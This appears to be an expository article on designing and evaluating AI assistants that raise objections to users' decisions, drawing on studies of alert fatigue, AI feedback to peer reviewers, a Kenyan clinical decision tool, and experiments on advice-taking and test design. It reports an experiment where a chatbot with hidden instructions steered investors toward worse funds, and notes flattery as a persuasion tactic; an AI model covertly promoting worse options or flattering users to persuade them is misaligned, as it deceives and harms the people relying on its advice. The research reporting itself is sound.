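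How the reviewer should word an objection also depends on the user's expertise. Von Davier and colleagues found that experts sometimes thought the challenges were condescending, while novices sometimes treated the assistant as an authority. For an expert, the reviewer could write, "You may have ruled this out already. If so, what was the reason?" A novice needs to know how sure the reviewer is and how to check the objection.

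A designer could let users choose how many objections they see and how much explanation comes with them. The setting should not hide a fault that would change the decision. It also won't stop users from paying less attention after weeks of objections.

### Rewriting a poor review

Suppose the café owner wants to keep the first café open until nine on weekdays. Each evening would cost an extra £120, and each customer brings in £3 after ingredients, so the owner needs 40 customers to break even. The owner expects 55, because 55 came on a trial evening, a Friday in December. An assistant replies:

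> You clearly haven't thought this through.
>
> 1. Your customer numbers are unrealistic.
> 2. Your staff will be exhausted.
> 3. You have ignored the competition.
> 4. Energy prices could rise.
> 5. You should have done market research.
> 6. People want alcohol in the evening, and you don't have a licence.
> 7. The neighbours will complain about noise.
> 8. You must not rush a decision like this.

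The most important objection is there, but it gives no reason and looks no more serious than the others. The fifth and eighth items scold the owner without identifying a fault in the plan. Energy makes little difference: if it accounts for £15 of the nightly cost and the price doubles, the owner needs 45 customers instead of 40, still well below the forecast. The owner knows more than the assistant about the staff, so that item should be a question. A usable version would be:

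> You already pay rent for the whole day, so it makes sense to count only the extra costs of opening late. On your figures, you need 40 customers an evening to break even. My main objection is to your forecast of 55, which comes from one Friday in December, when more people than usual may have been out. With 30 customers, you would lose £30 an evening. I have no figures for ordinary weekdays, so I can't tell you how likely that is. Opening late may still be a good idea, but one Friday is weak evidence for it. You could try four ordinary evenings, including a Monday and a Tuesday, before changing your hours. Have the people who would work until nine agreed to do it? I also have smaller points about competitors, energy, alcohol and noise, if you'd like to see them.

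In the new review, the assistant begins with something the owner got right but doesn't praise the plan as a whole. It admits what it doesn't know and replaces the complaint about market research with a test the owner can run.

If the owner replies, "I'm sure weekdays will be fine", the assistant should list the forecast as unchecked and mention it once more before the owner announces the new hours.

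## Whether users keep listening to objections

A well-worded objection doesn't help a user who has stopped reading objections. People stop for several reasons, the simplest being that too many earlier objections turned out to be wrong.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose 10 of the 100 claims in a user's plans are flawed. For illustration, say an eager reviewer flags 80% of the flawed claims and 20% of the sound ones, while a more selective one flags 60% and 5%.

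| | Eager reviewer | Stricter reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed claims flagged, out of 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Sound claims flagged, out of 90 | 18 | 4.5 |
| Total objections | 26 | 10.5 |
| Share of objections that are right | 31% | 57% |
| The same share if only 5 claims are flawed | 17% | 39% |
| The same share if 30 claims are flawed | 63% | 84% |

The eager reviewer finds two more flaws than the stricter one, but the user has to check about 15 more objections to get them.

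Even that advantage disappears if the user starts skipping objections. Someone who checks everything the stricter reviewer raises will find six flaws. To find more than six with the eager reviewer, they would have to check over three-quarters of its objections, knowing that most are wrong.

The last two rows show how much the results depend on the number of faults to find. If a reviewer teaches its user to make fewer mistakes, a larger share of its objections will be false alarms. The reviewer should therefore become more selective about which objections it raises as the user improves.

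### Ignored warnings in medicine and programming

For decades, software has warned clinicians about things like drug interactions, and they dismiss many of the warnings, a problem known as alert fatigue. Jessica Ancker and colleagues reported in 2017 that primary care clinicians became less likely to accept alerts as they received more of them, especially repeated ones. But they found no sign that clinicians tired of a newly introduced alert simply with time. This is fairly encouraging, because a designer can control how many objections an assistant raises and how often it repeats them.

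Good advice can also be too much work to use. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 study of radiologists by Sarah Lebovitz and colleagues. In two of the three departments studied, radiologists stopped using the AI's findings because they found it too demanding to reconcile those findings with their own.

Programmers use similar tools to scan code for likely bugs. In 2018, Caitlin Sadowski and colleagues at Google described a rule that when these tools comment during code review, fewer than 10% of their warnings should be false alarms. Google counted a warning as a false alarm if developers didn't act on it, even if it was technically correct. For 90% of its objections to be right in the example above, a reviewer that found six flaws would have to flag fewer than one of the 90 sound claims.

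Users can ignore even accurate objections if they come at the wrong time. Engineers at Facebook reported in 2019 that developers fixed almost none of the bugs listed by an overnight scan. When the same tool commented on new code during review, developers fixed over 70% of the bugs it reported. The false-alarm rate was the same, but the warnings now arrived while developers were still thinking about the code.

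Newer coding assistants ask their users to approve one action after another. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) call the result "approval fatigue", in which people keep approving but stop paying close attention. This is a position paper that draws partly on users' own accounts, but it still gives a reason not to judge an adversarial reviewer by how many objections users click to acknowledge.

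### AI feedback to peer reviewers

The largest experiment on AI criticism of people's written judgments took place at ICLR 2025, a major AI conference. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues randomly selected about half of the conference's 44,831 peer reviews to receive feedback (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, 2025). An hour after a reviewer posted one of these reviews, a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet privately suggested improvements. It looked for vague comments, questions the submitted paper had already answered, and unprofessional remarks.

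The researchers tried hard to avoid annoying people. Two copies of the model drafted suggestions, a third merged them, a fourth removed any that were wrong or nitpicky, and a fifth formatted the rest. The system then ran four automatic checks, and posted nothing if the feedback failed twice. It also gave no feedback on 2,692 reviews that were already good enough. Most of the others received three or four suggestions.

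Of the peer reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. The system's feedback therefore led roughly one in six to make changes they would not otherwise have made. Peer reviewers adopted about 18% of the suggestions. Those who revised their reviews adopted a larger share when they had received fewer suggestions, but the number was not randomly assigned, and weaker reviews may have received more.

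Two AI researchers compared 100 pairs of reviews without knowing which version was the original, and preferred the revised one 89% of the time. But Thakkar and colleagues had picked these pairs from reviews whose writers had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions. The result shows that acting on the feedback usually helped, but it doesn't show that the average review improved as much. Revised reviews were also about 80 words longer, and the paper cites evidence that length biases people's judgments of peer reviews.

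*Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* points out that people who ignored the feedback dilute its measured effect. The diluted figure understates how useful the feedback is when people act on it, but designers need that figure because real users will ignore feedback too.

The feedback did not significantly change how many papers the conference accepted. This is unsurprising, since most of the suggestions were about how peer reviewers expressed their opinions, not whether those opinions were right.

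#### Why peer reviewers found the feedback generic

*What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* reports a survey of 51 of the peer reviewers who had received this feedback and interviews with nine of them. On average, they rated the feedback slightly above neutral for relevance (4.5 out of 7) and about neutral for being constructive (3.9). Although 78% said they had intended to revise, only 57% did.

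That is still about twice the rate in the full experiment, so the survey probably attracted unusually willing people, which makes their complaints more worrying. Several said the AI had told them to add detail without saying what was missing. One had asked a paper's authors for another experiment and explained why, and the AI then suggested asking the authors why they hadn't done it.

Some interviewees admitted that their reviews had become clearer or more polite but still did not find the tool very useful. They considered wording a minor problem and wanted help with the hard parts of the job, such as checking whether an idea was new, finding related work and understanding benchmarks from another field.

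The system's cautious design may explain some of this. Thakkar and colleagues allowed it to say that a peer reviewer had misunderstood a paper only if it was certain and could quote the relevant passage, so it rarely did. It mostly asked people to be more specific, which is almost always sound advice but rarely tells them anything new. Designing a reviewer only to reduce false alarms can make its feedback accurate but too uninformative to be worth reading.

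In a survey, experienced peer reviewers were less likely than novices to revise their reviews. The correlation was modest (−0.30), and the survey can't show whether the experienced reviewers were stubborn or had written better reviews to begin with.

### A safety check in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested an AI reviewer on much more serious decisions. Its tool, AI Consult, checks clinicians' notes for mistakes during patient visits. Most of these clinicians are clinical officers, who complete three years of training and a one-year internship.

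The first version, introduced in 2024, gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits, and often ignored feedback that was correct. Penda then rebuilt the tool to run automatically with GPT-4o, as Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe. It now checks the notes whenever a clinician finishes an important section, such as the diagnosis, and shows one of three colours:

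- **Green** means that it found no concerns, and appears as a tick.
- **Yellow** means a moderate concern, and appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore.
- **Red** means a serious safety concern, and appears as a pop-up that the clinician has to read and acknowledge. The clinician can still leave the decision unchanged.

Penda reached this design by trial and error. At first the tool showed no green tick, so clinicians waited in case a warning was coming. An early version gave its feedback only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, by which time the clinician had often explained the plan and was embarrassed to take it back. Dismissing a red alert also triggered a new check each time, which produced a string of inappropriate pop-ups.

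Penda also had to adjust what triggered a red alert. Missing vital signs, such as temperature, stayed red because a clinician can't make a sound diagnosis without them. The tool had also been showing red for gaps in patients' histories. Those alerts were reasonable, but clinicians would have had to change how they worked too drastically to satisfy them, so Penda made that rule more lenient.

#### Whether clinicians heeded the alerts

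Over 11 weeks in early 2025, Korom and colleagues compared 57 clinicians who had the tool with 49 who did not. For the second group, the tool ran silently and recorded what it would have shown, so the researchers could calculate how many visits in each group ended with an unresolved red alert, which Penda called "left in red".

At the start, the left-in-red rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so seeing the alerts made little difference. Penda then made the tool faster and began coaching. Colleagues at each clinic explained how they used the tool, and managers told clinicians how their rates compared with other people's. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. Nobody tested the coaching separately from the faster software, so either could have caused the fall.

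Doctors who did not know which clinicians had the tool reviewed a sample of 5,666 visits. After the first month, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

Clinicians with the tool also began to avoid mistakes before it could flag them. The share of their visits in which the first check came up red fell from 45% to 35%, while in the other group it stayed between 45% and 50%. But the clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved got worse towards the end, which an average improvement can hide.

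The colours were a useful but rough guide to quality. The table shows how often the doctors found an error for each final colour the software gave.

| Last colour | Error in diagnosis | Error in treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

Green did not guarantee a correct diagnosis, and the doctors accepted more than half of the diagnoses left in red. The doctors' verdicts are also rough, because they often disagreed with one another. For decisions about which tests to order, the colour made no significant difference to the error rate.

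Penda was also a favourable setting for a reviewer because errors were common. The published figures imply that the doctors found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool. At that rate, even the eager reviewer from the first example would be right about 84% of the time. A careful professional's work would contain far fewer errors, so its reviewer would need to be much stricter about which objections to raise.

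#### The later trial

Penda's clinics then hosted a second trial, from April to July 2025, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of the AI's recommendations definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the recommendations fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

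The experts judged that only 28% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were justified. Since clinicians rejected the advice outright less than a quarter of the time, many of the unjustified decisions must have been partial responses. For instance, a clinician might stop an unnecessary antibiotic but not order the test the AI recommended. False alarms can't explain much of this, because most of the advice was good.

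It also suggests that the left-in-red rate made clinicians look more attentive to alerts than they were. An alert that turned yellow after a small edit counted as resolved, even if the clinician had ignored half of the advice. Managers were comparing clinicians on that rate, which gave clinicians a reason to clear red alerts as well as to treat the patient properly.

Experts gave higher ratings to the notes of clinicians who had the tool, including the diagnoses and treatment plans in them. The title of University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* appears to rest on these ratings. But the trial found no significant difference in how often clinicians used antibiotics correctly, or in how often treatment failed within 14 days (2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without). After adjustment for differences between clinics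 and clinicians, the estimate favoured the tool, but the difference could still be due to chance.

Individual alerts can still matter a great deal. Njeri, a clinician quoted by Michigan Public (2026), credits the tool with helping her spot a problem that a specialist later confirmed. "That child would have just gone home," she said. The trial's results suggest that such alerts were too rare, or that clinicians ignored them too often, to produce a large change in outcomes.

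### When users can choose a more agreeable assistant

Penda's clinicians were at work, where the tool ran whether or not they asked for it, but someone using an assistant at home can switch to another one. Hall and Hart found that people can engage more with a chatbot that challenges them and still be more eager to return to one that affirms their views.

Users' preference for agreeable assistants could outweigh a large difference in quality. If a challenging assistant kept 80% of its users each month and an agreeable one kept 95%, the challenging one would have 26% of its original users after six months and the agreeable one would have 74%. These rates are invented, because Hall and Hart measured what people said after one conversation, not whether they came back.

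Some people find being checked useful. In Korom and colleagues' survey, every clinician with AI Consult who replied said it had improved their care, although only 63% replied. The criticism was probably easier to take because it concerned a patient's illness rather than a quarrel of their own. A company offering a reviewer to the public might do better to make it a separate mode for important decisions than to have its everyday assistant challenge everything.

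### Staying silent some of the time

If advice takes effort to consider, an assistant might keep people's attention by giving it less often. Wolczynski and colleagues tested this with 455 people, who made eight personal finance decisions in about 15 minutes. For each decision, two options were equally good and the others were clearly worse. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice.

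One group received advice on every question. The researchers told the other group that the AI would give advice only when it was likely to help. On two of the middle four questions, that group saw only "No advice available." The software actually chose those two questions at random, so that the researchers could study the effect of withholding advice without making the remaining advice any better.

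On the last two questions, the AI always recommended a good option that the participant had not chosen, so its advice was quite similar to an objection from a reviewer that is never wrong. The table shows how often participants accepted the advice.

| | Advice every time | Silent on two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts (115 people) | 38% | 53% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73% | 68% |

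Experts seem to have kept listening because the AI sometimes stayed silent. When experts who received constant advice started with a wrong answer, they accepted the AI's correction 57% of the time in the early questions but only 41% later, even though it had never been wrong. Among experts whose AI sometimes stayed silent, acceptance rose from 61% to 67%. They also found it less tiring to weigh the AI's advice against their own judgment, but this explained only about two points of the 15-point difference in acceptance between the groups.

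For everyone else, silence did not make the task less tiring. They accepted slightly less advice afterwards, but the drop was not statistically significant.

When one group got no advice, the other was told to pick the alternative good option, sometimes after already choosing a good one. The experiment therefore partly compares giving no advice with giving advice that was correct but pointless. Wolczynski and colleagues looked for signs that repeated disagreement had put the experts off and found none. Still, the result better supports leaving out unhelpful objections than leaving out useful ones.

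Less confident users can't tell whether an assistant's silence means the plan is fine or the assistant has nothing to offer. A reviewer could help them with a message like Penda's green tick, such as "I checked the costs and the lease and found nothing that should change your decision." It should name what it checked, because a bare tick could reassure people too much. At Penda, about one in five diagnoses marked green contained an error.

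### Asking users to give reasons

Another way to keep people's attention is to make them explain their response to each suggestion. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested this in a data science course at a US university. Students wrote a short research proposal, and GPT-4.1 suggested eight changes. Four were sound and four were deliberately flawed. One of the flawed suggestions cited an invented theory, and others recommended irrelevant data, misinterpreted possible results or proposed an unsuitable structure.

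All 129 students in the main comparison accepted or rejected each suggestion separately. About half also had to write a brief reason each time.

| | No reasons | Written reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted sound suggestions | 81% | 86% |
| Accepted flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |
| Accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

Students who wrote reasons became more selective without becoming more suspicious of every suggestion. They accepted significantly fewer flawed suggestions and slightly more sound ones, though the increase was not significant. Extra clicks alone don't seem to help. In a third group, whose members could accept all suggestions at once, 32% accepted them all, about the same share as among students who had to click on each one.

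The method failed with students who treated it as a formality. Some wrote "it's reasonable", and some gave "Not really necessary" as their reason for rejecting every flawed suggestion. The most worrying answers were about the invented theory. Only 14 of the students who rejected it questioned whether it was true. Another 18 rejected it solely because it didn't fit their argument, and someone with confirmation bias would reject a good objection for the same reason.

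Writing reasons also takes time. Among students who did not accept every suggestion, the eight decisions typically took about five minutes with written reasons and two without. Those who wrote reasons accepted about one fewer flawed suggestion each. But half the suggestions were flawed, far more than a current model would normally produce. If one in eight were flawed and writing reasons had the same effect per flawed suggestion, people would spend about 12 extra minutes for every flawed suggestion they avoided.

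An adversarial reviewer should ask users for reasons only when an objection could change the decision. It should ask for reasons both for accepting the objection and for dismissing it, as Tao and colleagues did. If users have to explain only their dismissals, busy users will find it easier to give in, and some will abandon good plans to avoid typing a sentence.

### The lack of long studies

None of these experiments shows whether people still listen to a reviewer after a year. The two Penda studies each lasted about 12 weeks. At ICLR, the system commented on each review only once, and the experiments on silence and written reasons each took a single session. The experts' interest declined over eight questions, which is a warning sign, but nobody knows whether the decline would continue, level off or reverse once they had seen the advice prove useful.

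A long study would need to follow the same people, because an average across current users leaves out those who gave up on the tool. If users acted on fewer objections over time, the study would also have to determine whether they were making fewer mistakes, so that fewer objections deserved a response, or had stopped reading them. Penda's records can help distinguish these explanations because they show how often a first check came up red and how often clinicians left an alert unresolved. The second trial began four days after the first ended, so those records may already show how some clinicians responded over nearly six months.

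## Testing whether decisions improve

People can read a reviewer's objections, agree with them and still decide no better than before. To find out whether an adversarial reviewer helps, a designer needs an experiment with these steps:

1. Choose decisions whose right answers the evaluator already knows or will soon learn.
2. Ask each person for an answer and a confidence level before they see any objection.
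3. Have a computer randomly assign people to the reviewer or to a comparison group.
4. After the review, ask for the answer and the confidence level again.
5. Count helpful and harmful reversals separately in every group.

### Choosing decisions and recording answers

Opening a second café is a poor test case because the result comes late and proves little. An evaluator can instead use old decisions with recorded results, forecasts that resolve within weeks, or problems with a calculable answer. The results of old decisions may be in a model's training data, so private records are safer.

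The test decisions should be about as hard for the participants as real ones are for the intended users. Before the main experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tried out 30 questions on 90 students, who got 47% right on average. Questions that hard leave a reviewer plenty of mistakes to correct, so a good result may not carry over to professionals who are usually right.

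Confidence is worth recording because a review can help or harm people without changing their answers. The Brier score is one way to measure its accuracy. It is the squared gap between a stated probability and the result (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong), so lower is better. Suppose everyone is 90% confident and a reviewer lowers that to 70%. If 60% of them are right, the average score improves from 0.33 to 0.25. If 90% are right, their original confidence was accurate, and the average score worsens from 0.09 to 0.13.

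The evaluator also has to decide whether to reveal the right answers during the test. Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments discussed five questions with an assistant. When they learned the right answer after each conversation, an assistant that had been right every time persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. Without that feedback the figures were 38% and 48%, so a perfect record did not make the assistant more persuasive. Most users of a reviewer get little feedback on their decisions, so a test that supplies it will make them look better at spotting bad objections than they are.

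Asking for a first answer can itself change what people decide, as the experiments on committing early showed. If the finished product won't ask for one, the evaluator should add a group that sees the objections without answering first.

### Comparison groups

An assistant's measured benefit depends on what people would have done without it. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin (2026) makes this argument about chatbots in general. Testing an assistant as a reviewer requires at least four comparisons.

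| Group | What people get between the two answers | What the comparison reveals |
|---|---|---|
| No help | Nothing, and they answer again at once | The reviewer's total effect |
| Extra time | As many minutes to reconsider alone as the review takes | How much of the effect comes from a second look |
| Plain recommendation | The model's own answer, without objections | Whether objections do more than an answer would |
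| Wrong objections | Fluent objections that the evaluator knows are mistaken | How much damage the reviewer does when it is wrong |

Designers are most likely to leave out a comparison group that gets plain recommendations, the easiest alternative to build. In the trial of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking, people given plain recommendations beat people working alone, but people given critiques did not. Other features, such as the summaries in Córdova and colleagues' assistant, need their own comparison groups.

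The last group should ideally receive mistaken objections that the reviewer produced in earlier tests, since invented ones may be easier to spot. The evaluator should tell participants afterwards which objections were wrong. Jones and colleagues also warned people beforehand that the study involved some deception.

Even a sound objection can lead a user to drop a good plan, so the evaluator should record for every decision whether the first answer was right and whether the objection was sound.

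### Why wrong advice must be tested

An experiment from the University of Bayreuth shows how much an evaluator would miss by testing only good advice. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two funds that tracked the same invented index. Fund A took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value, while Fund B took 6 units and 3%.

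Someone who pays in 45 units at a time keeps the equivalent of 43 × 0.91 = 39.1 units with A and 39 × 0.97 = 37.8 with B, so A is better whatever the index does. Someone who pays in 100 units keeps the equivalent of 89.2 with A and 91.2 with B, so B is better. Every choice therefore had a right answer that didn't depend on luck or on how much risk a person likes.

Some investors chose alone. Others first talked to a chatbot built on GPT-5 mini, which had hidden instructions to promote one of the two funds, picked at random. A third group talked to a person who earned a commission if the investor chose a particular fund.

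| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the investor's bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Untrained person | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. That share rose by over 20 percentage points when the chatbot promoted the better fund and fell by almost 30 when it promoted the worse one. At these rates, the chatbot would improve choices overall only if it promoted the better fund more than about 55% of the time. Each figure for the chatbots and the untrained advisers comes from about 300 investors. The professionals advised only 200 investors in all, so their results are less precise.

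Investors knew that the bank might profit from their choice, but this did not reduce its chatbot's influence on them.

Bad advice also swayed people who would have chosen well alone. Among investors for whom fund B was better, 87.7% chose it without advice, but only 48.4% did when the neutral chatbot promoted fund A. Greubel and colleagues suggest that many of these investors may simply have picked the fund with the lower percentage fee. That shortcut happened to give them the right answer, but it would have given them little basis for rejecting the chatbot's argument.

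The chatbot recommended a fund and did not look for faults in the investor's reasoning, so an adversarial reviewer might have smaller effects in both directions. Investors chose a fund only once, after any advice, so the experiment can show how many more people ended up right or wrong, but not how many changed their minds.

Jones and colleagues found that assistants had little advantage when they argued for the truth. People were more open to a true claim than a false one only when they were very confident in their first answer. An evaluator therefore can't assume that users will recognize a bad objection.

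### Measures that can mislead

Satisfaction is a poor guide to whether advice helped. In the Bayreuth experiment, investors who talked to the neutral chatbot rated their satisfaction with its advice at 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. The difference is statistically significant but small compared with the fall in good choices, from 87% to 34%.

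Long replies to a reviewer may reflect careful thought or a quarrel. In the Bayreuth experiment, the amount of conversation didn't explain influence. Investors sent about as many messages to human advisers as to the chatbot, usually just one, but the chatbot influenced them more.

A reviewer has to change some answers to improve decisions, but the number of changed answers doesn't show whether decisions improved. Suppose 180 of 300 people (60%) start out right, and each of two reviewers changes 60 answers. The first corrects 50 wrong answers and makes 10 right ones wrong, so 73% of people end up right. The second corrects 20 and makes 40 wrong, so 53% end up right.

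Researchers often report measures with this weakness. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two of them. The switch fraction is how often people drop their first answer for the AI's. The weight of advice is how far they move towards it:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

If a café owner expects 180 customers, the assistant suggests 140 and the owner settles on 150, the weight given to the advice is −30 / −40 = 0.75. The revision improves the estimate if 145 customers turn up but makes it worse if 190 do. Such measures can also reward the wrong behaviour in an assistant, such as flattery, which was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion in Jones and colleagues' experiments.

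*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* provides a real example. People using one version of its interface followed 77.4% of the AI's correct advice, compared with 67.8% for another version. But they also rejected less of the incorrect advice, 35.4% compared with 43.8%. The first version did better overall only because the AI was right on 75% of the cases. If the AI had been right on fewer than about 47%, the second version would have done better.

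In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue that trust ratings can't show whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Twenty of the 22 studies they reviewed on this question used novices, so an evaluator building a reviewer for doctors or managers will find little in them about how such people respond.

### How many people a test needs

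A small test can easily miss a useful improvement. Suppose 60% of people in the comparison group give the right final answer, and the designer hopes the reviewer will raise this to 70%. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance, called the power, of detecting a real one. The number of people needed in each group is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²,

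where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.60, p₂ = 0.70 and p̄ = 0.65,

n = (1.96 × 0.6745 + 0.84 × 0.6708)² / 0.10² ≈ 355.5.

The test therefore needs about 356 people per group. The size of the hoped-for gain matters enormously:

| Right answers in the comparison group | With the reviewer | People needed per group |
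|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 82 |
| 60% | 70% | 356 |
| 60% | 65% | 1,471 |

Testing the reviewer against all four comparison groups raises the chance of at least one false positive. A simple correction is to divide the 5% significance threshold by four, which raises the required sample to about 506 people per group, or 2,530 in all.

A test needs fewer people if each person makes several decisions. If everyone makes eight, and the results of one person's decisions have a correlation of 0.1, then 356 × (1 + 7 × 0.1) / 8, or about 76 people per group, would be enough. But people may tire or learn as they go, and results from only eight decisions may not generalize well to other decisions.

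Even with 356 people per group, a study can estimate the separate reversal rates only roughly. About 214 of them would start out right. If 10% of those gave up their answer, the true rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 14%. If 30% of the 142 who started out wrong corrected their answer, the plausible range would be about 22% to 38%. A designer who mainly wants to know how much damage the reviewer does should recruit more people who are likely to be right at the start.

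### Evidence from business decisions

The main experiment on business plans, a natural subject for an adversarial reviewer, tested assistants that mostly helped people build their plans. *Beyond Black Boxes*, published in *Strategy Science*, describes a trial with 976 managers. Each wrote a plan for a profitable start-up that would halve restaurant food waste within five years, estimated its chance of success, and then revised it. A third worked alone, a third could use GPT-4o, and a third could use Aristotle, a specialised version of GPT-4o. Aristotle had three assistants, none of which was assigned to find faults: one directed each request, one brainstormed ideas, and one explained and coached.

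The table shows how much more each measure rose with AI than without it.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Aristotle |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's estimate of success, in percentage points | +1.7 (not quite significant) | +3.3 |
| Manager's confidence in the plan, on a scale of 1 to 7 | +0.21 | +0.23 |
| Quality as rated by experts, on a scale of 1 to 5 | +0.26 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Quality, managers with at least ten years' experience | +0.20 (not significant) | +0.42 |

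Both kinds of AI made managers more confident, but on average only the ordinary chatbot improved experts' ratings of their plans. Aristotle improved those ratings only among the 184 experienced managers. These managers' confidence also rose by a statistically significant 0.39 points, although the abstract describes their improvement as a gain without inflated confidence. The extra confidence may have been justified, since their plans had improved.

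That result needs to be replicated before anyone bases a design on it. The researchers looked at several outcomes in several subgroups, and the effect was only just significant (p = 0.046). Among experienced managers, Aristotle and GPT-4o differed by 0.22 points, about the same as the margin of uncertainty on either figure.

Among the 113 managers with doctorates, Aristotle raised estimates of success by 8.4 points with no significant gain in quality. These managers were more likely than others to hand it the whole task, and 64% of them sent it only one message. An adversarial reviewer would at least make it harder to hand over the whole task, since users would have to supply a plan for it to criticize.

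The results for the managers who worked alone show why a test needs an extra-time group. They raised their estimates of success by an average of 5.15 points just from rereading and revising their plans. A before-and-after study without such a group would have included that rise in Aristotle's measured effect, on top of the 3.3 points Aristotle itself added.

The trial measured how good the start-up plans looked to raters. It couldn't test whether the plans would work, because nobody founded the start-ups. Experts and AI raters agreed only modestly on the plans' quality. When the researchers sorted the ratings into thirds, agreement was 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

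Liu, Manson and colleagues (2026) propose a more relevant comparison in *Beyond the Recommender*, a work-in-progress paper for AMCIS, an information systems conference. They plan to test an AI that challenges managers against one that recommends a decision. They expect the challenging AI to improve decisions by making people think through more of the information, but also to tire them. They have yet to publish results.

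### Two registered trials

Registering a trial in advance makes it harder for researchers to drop inconvenient results or choose a more favorable measure later. Two entries in the American Economic Association's registry are relevant to adversarial reviewers, but neither lists results.

The first trial, *Chatbots as Idea Evaluation Sparring Partners* (Just, 2025), is closer to the subject. Participants discuss a business idea with a chatbot that is supportive, plays devil's advocate, argues both sides or has no special role. Some rate the idea before and after the conversation and others only afterwards, so the trial could show whether rating the idea first changes the effect of criticism. Just planned about 950 evaluations and expected to finish in November 2025, but no paper seems to have appeared.

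One of Just's measures of quality is how close a rating comes to the group's average. Averages are often more accurate than individual ratings, so this is a reasonable stand-in when nobody knows how an idea will turn out. But if a devil's advocate talks someone out of a correct minority opinion, that will count as an improvement.

The other trial, *Theory-Based Acquisition Strategies* (2025), uses real results. At least 400 managers in biotechnology and medical technology assess an actual company takeover with web search alone, with ChatGPT, or with Aristotle. The researchers scheduled the sessions to end on November 30, 2026. They will compare the managers' forecasts with the stock market's reaction to the deal. They will also use the Brier score to measure how well the managers predicted whether the deal would meet seven objectives over three years. The long-term results will not be available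 before the last quarter of 2028.

Everyone in this trial judges the same takeover, which limits what even a good outcome measure can show. Suppose one assistant leads managers to give an objective an 80% chance and another leads them to give it 60%. If the company meets the objective, the first group's score is 0.04 and the second's is 0.16, where lower is better. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.64 and 0.36. An assistant that makes everyone more optimistic will therefore appear to improve judgment if this deal goes well, so a test of judgment needs many deals, including some that failed.

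### Meta-analyses of people working with AI

With so few direct tests, designers may turn to broader research on people and AI working together. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. On tasks that involved choosing between options, the shortfall was 0.27.

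The results depended largely on whether people or the AI did better alone. In one set of experiments, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people using the AI 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If that holds for objections, an adversarial reviewer will be safest with users who know their subject, although those users also start with more correct answers that an objection could lead them to abandon.

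*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that these experiments predate the most capable language models and mostly tested systems that sort cases into categories. But in *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI and found much the same pattern. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell 0.35 standard deviations short of whichever did better alone, people or AI.

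The second figure rests on only 171 of the results, because few of the experiments also measured the AI alone. Anyone evaluating an AI reviewer should record how often the model gets the right answer without a user. If the model alone is right 90% of the time and users are right 75% of the time after its review, users would do better to ask it for the answer, at least when they are willing to hand over the decision.

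In the new synthesis, people also gained more when the AI gave explanations or when they and the AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis had found no significant effect of either. The new findings are correlations across very different experiments. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Neither synthesis separates objections from other kinds of help, so neither shows whether an adversarial reviewer works.

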